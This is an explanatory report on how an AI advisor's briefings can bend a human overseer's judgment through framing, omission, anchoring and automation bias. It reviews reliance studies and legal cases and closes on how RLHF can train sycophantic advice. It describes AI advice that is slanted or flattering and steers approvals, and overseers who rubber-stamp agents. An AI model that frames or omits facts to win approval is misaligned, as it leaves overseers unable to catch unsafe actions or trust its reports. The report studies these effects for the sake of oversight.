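# When an AI Advisor's Influence Compromises a Human Overseer's Independent Judgment

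## What does it mean for an AI advisor to compromise an overseer's judgment?

Human oversight of AI means giving a person, the overseer, the authority to approve, refuse, correct or stop what an AI system does or proposes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The overseer monitors what the system does and intervenes when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it.

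Overseers seldom have time to review everything themselves, so they increasingly use an AI advisor, a system that reads the material and then summarises it, ranks the options or recommends one. The overseer still formally makes the decision, but it is less clear how much of its substance they determine. An overseer exercises independent judgment when they reach a decision by weighing the relevant considerations and are able and willing to depart from the advice. Good advice informs that judgment, but other advice replaces or distorts it, and the overseer may not notice.

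People in quite different jobs act as overseers. A software developer oversees an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks largely on its own, each time it pauses for permission to run a command. A release reviewer decides whether to release a new version of a system to users, often based on test reports that another AI system compiled.

In Britain, officials who decide asylum claims use a language model to summarise interview transcripts, some of them 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the tool saved 23 minutes per case. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) confirmed that the tool went into operation in April 2026 and that officials must still read all the evidence. Judges have started using AI for summaries too. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025),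 a First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) case about which documents the tax authority had to hand over, Judge Christopher McNall disclosed having used AI to summarise the parties' papers. The judge had checked the summaries, and cited the principle that a reader must be able to see that "the judge has brought their own independent judgment to bear".

The caseworker and the judge count as overseers here because the AI's output has no effect until they adopt it, even though they don't supervise an AI agent the way the developer does.

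### What the overseer needs

Authority to refuse is only part of it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only under four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can actually change what happens. A stop button that does nothing is a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
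- Self-control: the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through, which an exhausted or terminally bored person cannot.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

An AI advisor mainly affects the overseer's epistemic access. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. An advisor's briefing does part of all three for the overseer. Information it leaves out is unavailable unless the overseer goes looking for it, information at the bottom of the page is easy to miss, and the wording already carries an interpretation. An overseer can therefore hold every formal power and still depend on the advisor for any reason to use one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a human in the loop is a solution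 only if that human "can independently see into the loop". Otherwise, oversight tends towards what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### The hospital's dose checker

Suppose a hospital runs software that checks drug doses and warns staff about dangerous ones. An AI agent proposes a change to that software, and the hospital's safety officer must approve or refuse it. An AI assistant writes the officer a one-page briefing. The briefing sets out three options, one labeled "recommended". It puts the risk that the change is unsafe at 2% and lists the tests that the change passed.

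Two more figures matter. Of all such changes, 80% are safe. And the officer should approve only when at least 90% sure, because a faulty dose checker can kill people. (A 90% bar amounts to treating an unsafe approval as nine times as bad as a needless refusal.)

Before opening the briefing, the officer is 80% sure the change is safe, which is short of the 90% needed for approval, so they should refuse or ask for more. In odds, the officer starts at 4 to 1 in favour of "safe" and needs to reach 9 to 1, so the briefing must be at least 2.25 times as likely to appear when the change is safe as when it is unsafe. If the 2% estimate is sound, the officer ends up 98% sure and should approve. But if the assistant would have written much the same briefing about an unsafe change, the briefing is almost no evidence of safety, and the officer should still be only about 80% sure, however confident they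 feel after reading it.

The value of oversight therefore depends on judgment that the system under review does not control. The hospital pays a safety officer to stop the fifth of changes that are unsafe. If the agent, or an assistant that shares its errors, can reliably get the officer to approve changes, the officer's approval no longer separates safe changes from unsafe ones.

### Four situations that look alike

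The hospital sees only a recommendation followed by an approval. At least four different processes could produce that sequence, and the advisor compromises the officer's judgment in only one of them.

**Wrong advice.** The assistant makes an honest error, and the true risk is 15%. The officer reads the page carefully, checks what can reasonably be checked, finds no problems and approves. The decision is bad because the information was wrong, but the officer's judgment worked properly. Human experts also give wrong advice, and in both cases the remedy is to improve the advice.

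Researchers who study reliance on AI distinguish the quality of the advice from the person's response to it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which a person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. Abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice is over-reliance. Keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice is also an error, called "incorrect self-reliance". The scheme needs the first answer because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a researcher without it cannot tell whether a person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. Likewise, the officer's approval alone does not show which of these happened.

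Following an AI advisor is often the right thing to do, so a definition of compromised judgment that included all deference would be useless. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was correct on 75% of trials. They overrode it on 30.5% of trials, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer with an error. They responded appropriately, by following good advice or rejecting bad advice, about 64% of the time, while accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%.

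Judged by average performance, that is a case for automatic deference. But an officer who always follows the assistant adds nothing when the assistant is wrong, which is when the officer is needed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference, so a user who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying. By that standard, the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* showed limited ability. The published figures imply that they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. More elaborate displays raised their scores only because people accepted more of the AI's recommendations, not because they got better at spotting its mistakes.

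Reliance is probably justified when the overseer has a reason for trust that does not come from the advisor, such as a record of how its past 2% estimates turned out, and remains ready to depart from the advice when something does not fit. An officer who knows that the assistant's estimates have held up over several hundred changes, and who still opens the test logs when a change touches an unfamiliar drug, is relying heavily on the assistant while judging independently.

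**Inattentive approval.** The officer has eleven of these to get through before lunch and signs without having been persuaded of anything. Mitchell and colleagues call the effect of repeatedly approving an agent's actions "approval fatigue." According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% stopped it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

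The exact figure should be treated with caution, because Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were working in a test environment where they had little of their own to lose. But the dangerous command was in plain view, not hidden by clever wording, and most people still allowed it. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so people can evidently scrutinize a request when it looks like a real decision.

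Wrong advice and inattentive approval often occur together. *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes two judges who withdrew opinions that contained invented citations. An intern and a law clerk had used generative AI, and the judges did not catch the errors. The opinions were defective, but it would be odd to say that the AI had influenced how the judges thought.

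**Influence that bends judgment.** In this case the officer reads every line and thinks about it, but the way the assistant selected and arranged the facts still determines the decision. The officer would have refused if the assistant had presented the same facts in a different order or included one it left out. Every statement on the page may be true, and the recommendation may even be correct. If the change happens to be safe, no patients are harmed, but the officer's approval was still no safeguard, because the officer could have approved an unsafe change in the same way.

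Bent judgment is the hardest of the four to detect, because people are poor at noticing it in themselves. In the Home Office's pilot, no interviewee felt that the AI summary had influenced their decision. This is at most mildly reassuring, mainly because people whose judgment had shifted without their noticing would have given the same answer. There were also only eleven interviews, and specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries that they found inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot provided better evidence by comparing the quality of decisions made with and without the tool. It found no difference, although the Home Office describes the pilots as small.

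### How a briefing can bend a decision

Four terms cover most of the ways in which this happens.

*Framing* is presenting the same facts in words, order or categories that favour one choice. "The new version catches 97 of every 100 dangerous doses" and "the new version misses 3 of every 100" report the same test result but give different impressions. Selecting which options to present is also framing. If all three options in the briefing are ways of releasing the change, the officer ends up choosing how to release it and overlooks refusal, even though no one has argued against it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes the general point, mostly about careers and other life choices, that AI systems help define what a decision is about and which courses look realistic before anyone decides.

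*Selective presentation* is saying only true things while leaving out facts that would matter to the decision. The briefing lists forty tests that the change passed but omits that nobody tested children's doses. Listing passed tests is especially effective because, as Mitchell and colleagues report, experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code which passes its tests is correct. The campaigners at Open Rights Group object that summarising an asylum case "necessarily requires omission", which is true, but it is equally true of any summary by a human official. An omission is therefore a problem only when the missing fact is material, meaning that the decision could realistically have been different if the summary had included it.

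*Anchoring* is the pull of a first number or proposal on the judgment that follows it. An officer who would have put the risk at 12% working alone settles on 5% after first seeing the assistant's estimate of 2%. This shift changes the decision, because the officer must refuse when 88% sure but may approve when 95% sure. Psychologists measure such shifts with the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. An officer who wrote down 12% before reading the briefing and then moved to 5% would have moved seven of the ten points, a weight of 0.7. The measure cannot show whether moving was a mistake, since the officer ought to move towards an estimate that rests on good evidence. The concern is that an estimate may shift the officer's judgment just as much when nothing supports it.

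*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose a ward pharmacist emails the officer to report that the trial version let a tenfold overdose through. The officer reads the email, looks again at the 2% and still approves. This can happen even when the briefing isn't slanted, if the reader trusts the machine more than its performance justifies.

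### Why look to the law

An AI advisor raises much the same question that courts have long faced with human advisors. A clerk drafts the judgment, an official briefs the minister, or a lawyer or trusted relative explains the contract, and somebody else signs. If a dispute follows, the court must decide whether the advisor spoiled the decision, and it can hardly settle that by asking the person who signed. Judges have therefore looked at outside evidence, such as what material the decision-maker had and who prepared it. They have also had to allow for ordinary advice, because no minister could function without it. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, recalls in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that officials may take advice so long as nobody dictates the decision to them, and contrasts this with a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp".

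Recent cases partly settle how these doctrines apply to AI advisors, and the rest is analogy. In the clearest case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that AI had invented every legal authority in the award, and that the court likened AI tools to law clerks, who may assist with a decision but must not drive it. The arbitrator maintained that he had reasoned through the case himself and had asked the tool only for supporting citations.

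Elsewhere the law is unsettled. *LaPaglia v. Valve*, an American petition accusing an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute, ended in December 2025 when the court found that it lacked jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. The immigration-law site EIN reports a legal opinion that the Home Office's asylum tools may breach duties of fairness, but the opinion doesn't bind any court. The doctrines of undue influence and apparent bias are even further from covering AI advisors, because judges built them around relations between people, where the advisor has loyalties, something to gain, or a hold over the person who signs. Each doctrine raises a separate question of whether a language model has anything equivalent.

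## How far do anchors, wording and order move a human reviewer?

Most experiments use one of two measures. One is the weight of advice, which as a formula is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the hospital's safety officer starts at a 20% risk, sees the assistant's estimate of 2% and settles on 11%, the officer has moved 9 of a possible 18 points, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it fully. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice, and undefined when the first estimate already matches it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that researchers often clip weights to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide the true size of the effect.

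The anchoring index measures how far seeing a number moves people's answers, without requiring an estimate from them beforehand. Researchers show two groups different numbers, then divide the difference between the groups' median answers by the difference between the numbers shown. If officers who see 2% give a median answer of 5%, and officers who see 20% give a median of 14%, the index is 9 ÷ 18, or 0.5. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) credits the index to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995).

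Like the weight of advice, the index cannot show whether people had good reason to move. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) addresses this by computing the index once with an informative number and once with an irrelevant one, then subtracting the second from the first. The paper tests language models, but the method suits human reviewers equally well. A larger difference means they are better at telling evidence from noise.

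### The pull of a number

People generally adopt advice only in part. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate on average. They also cite a study in which family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk gave its advice a mean weight of about 0.54. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment with 69 participants that estimated weights of 0.65 for what it calls enterprise AI, 0.55 for personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert. The uncertainty range for the human expert was 0.37 to 0.71, so this ranking is unreliable.

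Giving advice a weight near one half is roughly right if the advice is honest, independent of your own estimate, and about as accurate as that estimate. On these averages, people seem to give too little weight to human advice and about the right amount to AI advice.

Numbers that carry no information about a case can also shift expert judgment. In a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues, experienced legal professionals recommended sentences after seeing random numbers, which in one experiment they had produced themselves by throwing two dice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts that the sentences still shifted towards the numbers. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing both influenced decisions.

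AI estimates are harder to interpret because they usually carry information. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on screen. The estimates came from a real AI, and about half were highly accurate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure.

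The experts did better overall with assistance, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. Some of those reversals would probably have happened anyway, since people who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, don't always give the same answer. Time pressure did not make the reversals more common, but it pushed the resulting answers further from the truth.

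### Wrong recommendations and the professionals who see them

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the most alarming figures, run by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

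| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops somewhat overstate the harm, because they are measured against good advice rather than no advice. The same is true of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

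Physicians offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so the loss on those cases may have been around twice that. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to do so.

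Bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered participants' accuracy well below their unaided level.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. They were far from accepting the AI's answers blindly, but also far from being a reliable safeguard against its errors.

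Outside medicine, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with help from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI they had. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The equal rates are less surprising given that discrimination is often visible only as a pattern across many decisions, so a reviewer who sees one applicant at a time may have no way to detect it.

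Judges appear harder to move, although the available figures are hard to interpret. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2019 experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. It also reports that judges who received recommendations from the PSA, a risk score for defendants, followed them 70% of the time. That 70% is weak evidence of influence because we don't know what the judges thought before they saw the recommendations.

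*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that professionals can resist poor advice. In the study, 228 US critical care physicians reviewed up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of five experts had already graded every possible treatment. The AI did well on ordinary patients but badly on these cases. Always following its single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, though the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

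Physicians who saw the AI's advice chose the exact treatment it named far more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%), and the increase was not detectably different for good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, many chose a similar treatment instead, such as slightly more fluid or a different dose of the drugs that raise blood pressure, and those adjusted plans were much better. One physician described spending more time on the patient because it felt like someone was watching. These results suggest that a reviewer who can amend a proposal may be better protected against poor advice than one who, like the officer with the dose checker, can usually only approve or refuse it.

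### Checking an answer you have already seen

In these trials people mostly had to decide what to do. An overseer often has the slightly different job of working out whether the AI's answer is right, with time to investigate. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways people could do this reliably even when the AI knows more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), whose title refers to people's tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs, reports two experiments on this problem.

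For the chat experiment, the researchers recruited 192 people online. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half of the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, before chatting.

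Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 56% to about 70%, but the model alone would have scored 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved less towards that answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not enough to outperform the model.

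The research experiment gave people a much better chance to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers screened for diligence each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they recorded a first view, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web to check it. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a disputed Lojban word.

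The list of suggested questions made no overall difference to accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. It did slight harm in the first wave of participants. Recchia and colleagues suggest that it split people's attention, and their experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would lead to anything useful.

More worryingly, participants were more confident in the AI's answer after the 20 minutes of research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This held in the second wave too, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues think that people who confirmed some detail of the answer became more confident in its conclusion as a result.

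That is plausible, but questions that fool GPT-4 may also fool a layperson with a search engine, whether or not they have read its answer first. To tell these explanations apart, you need people who do the same research without seeing the AI's answer. The experiment had only ten of them, and they averaged 73%, the same as everyone else.

The spread of scores did differ. Two of the ten unassisted participants scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. The assisted participants' scores clustered closely around the AI's own 75%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits what we would expect if seeing the AI's answers raises weak reviewers' scores and lowers those of strong reviewers. That would be worse for oversight on balance, because strong reviewers are the most likely to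 catch the AI's mistakes.

### Wording, format and defaults

The classic medical example of framing is *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), in which Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, patients and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a 10% risk of dying straight away. When the researchers described the outcomes as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they described the same outcomes as death rates. The doctors were no less susceptible than the patients.

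The format of AI advice can have a similar effect. Sivaraman and colleagues presented one model's ranking of treatments in three ways: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time with the recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. Only the gap between the recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant. Physicians who saw the "avoid" list rejected the treatments on it even when one of them was good.

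Defaults are well studied in other settings. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), an analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues of 58 studies, found that preselecting an option shifted choices towards it by about two thirds of a standard deviation on average, with wide variation. Most of those studies concerned choices by consumers, patients or employees. Professionals who must justify their decisions may be less likely to accept a default, but they may also be busier and so more likely to accept it.

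An AI can influence an overseer more subtly by helping to draft a decision. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they stated in a later survey. An officer who lets the assistant draft the reasons for approval might likewise come to believe them, though deciding whether a drug checker is safe is not much like having a view on social media.

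AI advice can also narrow the choices people consider. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. Raising the stakes did not detectably change this. The advice made people more accurate on average, so some of the extra willingness to answer was justified. But "I don't know" is often the correct answer for an overseer. An officer who is 80% sure when the decision requires 90% confidence should ask for more tests, and a confident briefing makes that harder to remember.

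Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, found that the order in which participants heard from advisers made no difference to how much they approved of each. Whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after forming their own seems to matter more. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they saw it first.

### Do expertise, warnings and explanations protect people?

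Expertise only partly protects reviewers from an AI's errors. When the AI was wrong in the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathologists relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. However, confidence felt while using the AI was associated with greater reliance. An overseer's certainty after reading a briefing is therefore a poor indicator of how independently they judged it.

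General warnings look weak. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. Recchia and colleagues told their freelancers that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Neither study compared warned with unwarned people, so the training and the warning may have done some good, but they clearly didn't solve the problem. Thomson Reuters mentions some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias when they know about it and are motivated to correct it, which would favour specific warnings over general ones. For example, the officer can act on "This estimate rests on no tests in children" but not on "AI can make mistakes".

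Distrust doesn't protect reviewers either, since someone who is sincerely sceptical of an AI may still shift as much as anyone else. Aydin and Malle gave 196 people two finely balanced legal cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea, with a short argument for one side of each. Some participants believed the argument came from a human adviser, and others believed it came from an AI. The arguments moved people by 5 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, whichever adviser they thought had made them. Participants approved of the AI less, but their approval was unrelated to how far they moved.

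Explanations have the most disappointing record, because so many proposals for trustworthy AI rely on them. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

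Chanda and colleagues' experiment suggests why. Their physicians rated whether each of the AI's sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. When the AI was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they saw support and 34.0% if they did not.

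Those ratings were not randomly assigned, so the causation may run partly the other way, since a physician who already found the answer convincing might have read the source more generously. Still, the physicians were checking the sources, as reviewers should, and most of them gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to fit. Citations help an overseer when a wrong answer comes with visibly irrelevant sources, but they are dangerous when the sources look plausible.

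### Own view first, a choice of options, the other side

The obvious defence against an anchor is to make people commit to a judgment before they see it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what happens then, from ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and other subjects. People kept their own judgment in 80% of the cases where it conflicted with incorrect AI advice, but they adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the conflicts where the AI was right.

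So a prior commitment seems to protect people from bad advice mainly by making them resist all advice. It is unclear whether committing first has to make people resist good advice this much. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors saw the AI's opinion first and others gave their own first. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and they accepted correct advice 64% of the time, perhaps because they had sources to read.

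Berger and colleagues propose going further and never showing the human the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. Recombining existing judgments this way gave accuracy 4.45 percentage points higher than ordinary AI advice did. The method needs a second reviewer in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

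The scheme is attractive for many purposes but has a serious drawback for oversight. Accuracy rises by about 10 points when the AI is right but falls by about 12 when it is wrong, because people tend to find the same cases hard as the AI does, and the second person often repeats its mistake. Average accuracy improves because the AI was right 77% of the time. On these figures, the advantage disappears once an error made when the AI is wrong is about three times as bad as one made when it is right. The hospital treats an unsafe approval as nine times as bad as a needless refusal, so if the AI errs mostly by recommending unsafe changes, the officer would be better off with the advice.

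Offering several options instead of one is meant to leave more room for judgment, much as a range of 1% to 15% might leave more room than a single figure of 2%. But in the sepsis trial, physicians given two or three options did about as well as physicians with no AI, and they tended to choose the listed options whether those were good or bad. Some found the options confusing, and one wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." These options were treatments rather than probabilities, and an honest range shows how uncertain an estimate is, which a list of treatments does not. Still, there is no reason to assume that a less definite briefing automatically makes the reader more independent.

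Showing reviewers arguments for both answers looks more promising. In Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, participants who had read such arguments moved less towards the model's answer. Their odds on it roughly tripled, while other participants' odds rose about fivefold. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and their overall accuracy did not fall significantly. The result about wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, and these participants' probabilities were somewhat less well calibrated. Even so, this was the only low-effort measure tested that improved performance when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs the improvement.

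Aydin and Malle's second experiment had a similar result. When 211 new participants heard opposing arguments from a human and an AI adviser, the gap between the effects of the arguments for and against shrank from 14 points to about 7 in the parole case, and from 16 to about 10 in the insanity case. Because this compares separate groups of people, the exact reduction isn't reliable. But opposing arguments take time to read and can make a bad option look respectable. If the evidence that a change is unsafe is overwhelming, the officer gains little from an eloquent case for approving it.

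### From the laboratory to the hospital

These effects probably run in the same direction for trained overseers, but their size probably differs. Experimenters plant errors at rates no hospital would tolerate, such as three cases in six. They also tend to use written cases, unfamiliar tools and participants who will never meet the patient. A real safety officer knows the software, can call the ward and will be held accountable if a patient dies.

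Several of these differences have opposing effects. Rare errors do less total harm, but they give a reviewer little practice at spotting them and little reason to look. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people make less effort as an AI gets better, so a lower-quality AI can produce better joint results. Participants in a trial also know that someone is studying their decisions, which presumably keeps them alert. The stakes that experimenters can offer have had little effect so far. The $15 bonuses did not stop people from growing more confident in wrong answers.

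Field trials are somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier was barely better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption. The evidence is weaker than that, because the notes would also look alike if the AI mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. A few copied errors among many ordinary cases would also be hard to see.

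The largest trial, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with dedicated training in its use, the same assistant with only general training, or no assistant. At median exposure to the assistant with dedicated training, a district resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The training also steered judges towards using the assistant to summarize and improve text, and away from asking it open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

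That is good evidence that courts can adopt such a tool without an obvious collapse in quality. It doesn't show what the judges did when the assistant was wrong. Appeals are a crude test of that, since a party who loses because of a slanted summary may never find out. In the controlled experiments, researchers plant errors and can measure whether people catch them, but the conditions are artificial. The field trials have real cases and real judges, but nobody planted any errors, and it would be hard to justify doing so with real patients and litigants.

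## Why would an AI advisor slant its advice, and does reliance grow?

In most of those experiments, researchers chose the errors. A real advisor's errors come from how people built, trained and configured it, so they can lean consistently in one direction. Suppose the hospital's assistant judges 90 of every 100 changes correctly and the safety officer always follows it. If the ten mistakes split evenly, five unsafe changes reach the wards and the hospital refuses five safe ones. If the assistant instead calls ten unsafe changes safe, ten of the 20 unsafe changes reach the wards. The hospital treats an unsafe approval as nine times as bad as a needless refusal, so the one-sided mistakes do nearly twice as much harm (90 against 50) at the same accuracy.

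Nobody has to plan such a slant. Ordinary training and ordinary business decisions can produce it.

### Training on approval

Developers usually refine a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

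Advice can become slanted when raters like an answer for the wrong reason. A rater who can't check the test logs for a software change may well prefer a briefing that fits what they already think over one that is slightly more accurate. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which raters chose flattering answers over correct ones at significant rates. The reward model then learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

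Training can turn raters' mild preference into a model's strong tendency. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their reward scores and β sets the penalty for straying from the original model. If raters prefer the agreeable briefing 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. With β set at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that wrote the agreeable briefing half the time before training would then write it 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this theoretical optimum but shifts the odds in the same direction.

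*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can fix this, because the flaw lies in asking people which answer is better. That seems right about collecting more comparisons from the same raters, since their errors would not average out, but too pessimistic about raters who have the time and documents to check the answers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) is more cautious about the cause. It notes that earlier work often left unclear whether the reward model, the training algorithm or their interaction was responsible. It proposes constraining training so that the model does not become more inclined to agree with users but otherwise stays as close as possible to what normal training would have produced. This prevents an increase in agreeableness but would not remove any that the model already had.

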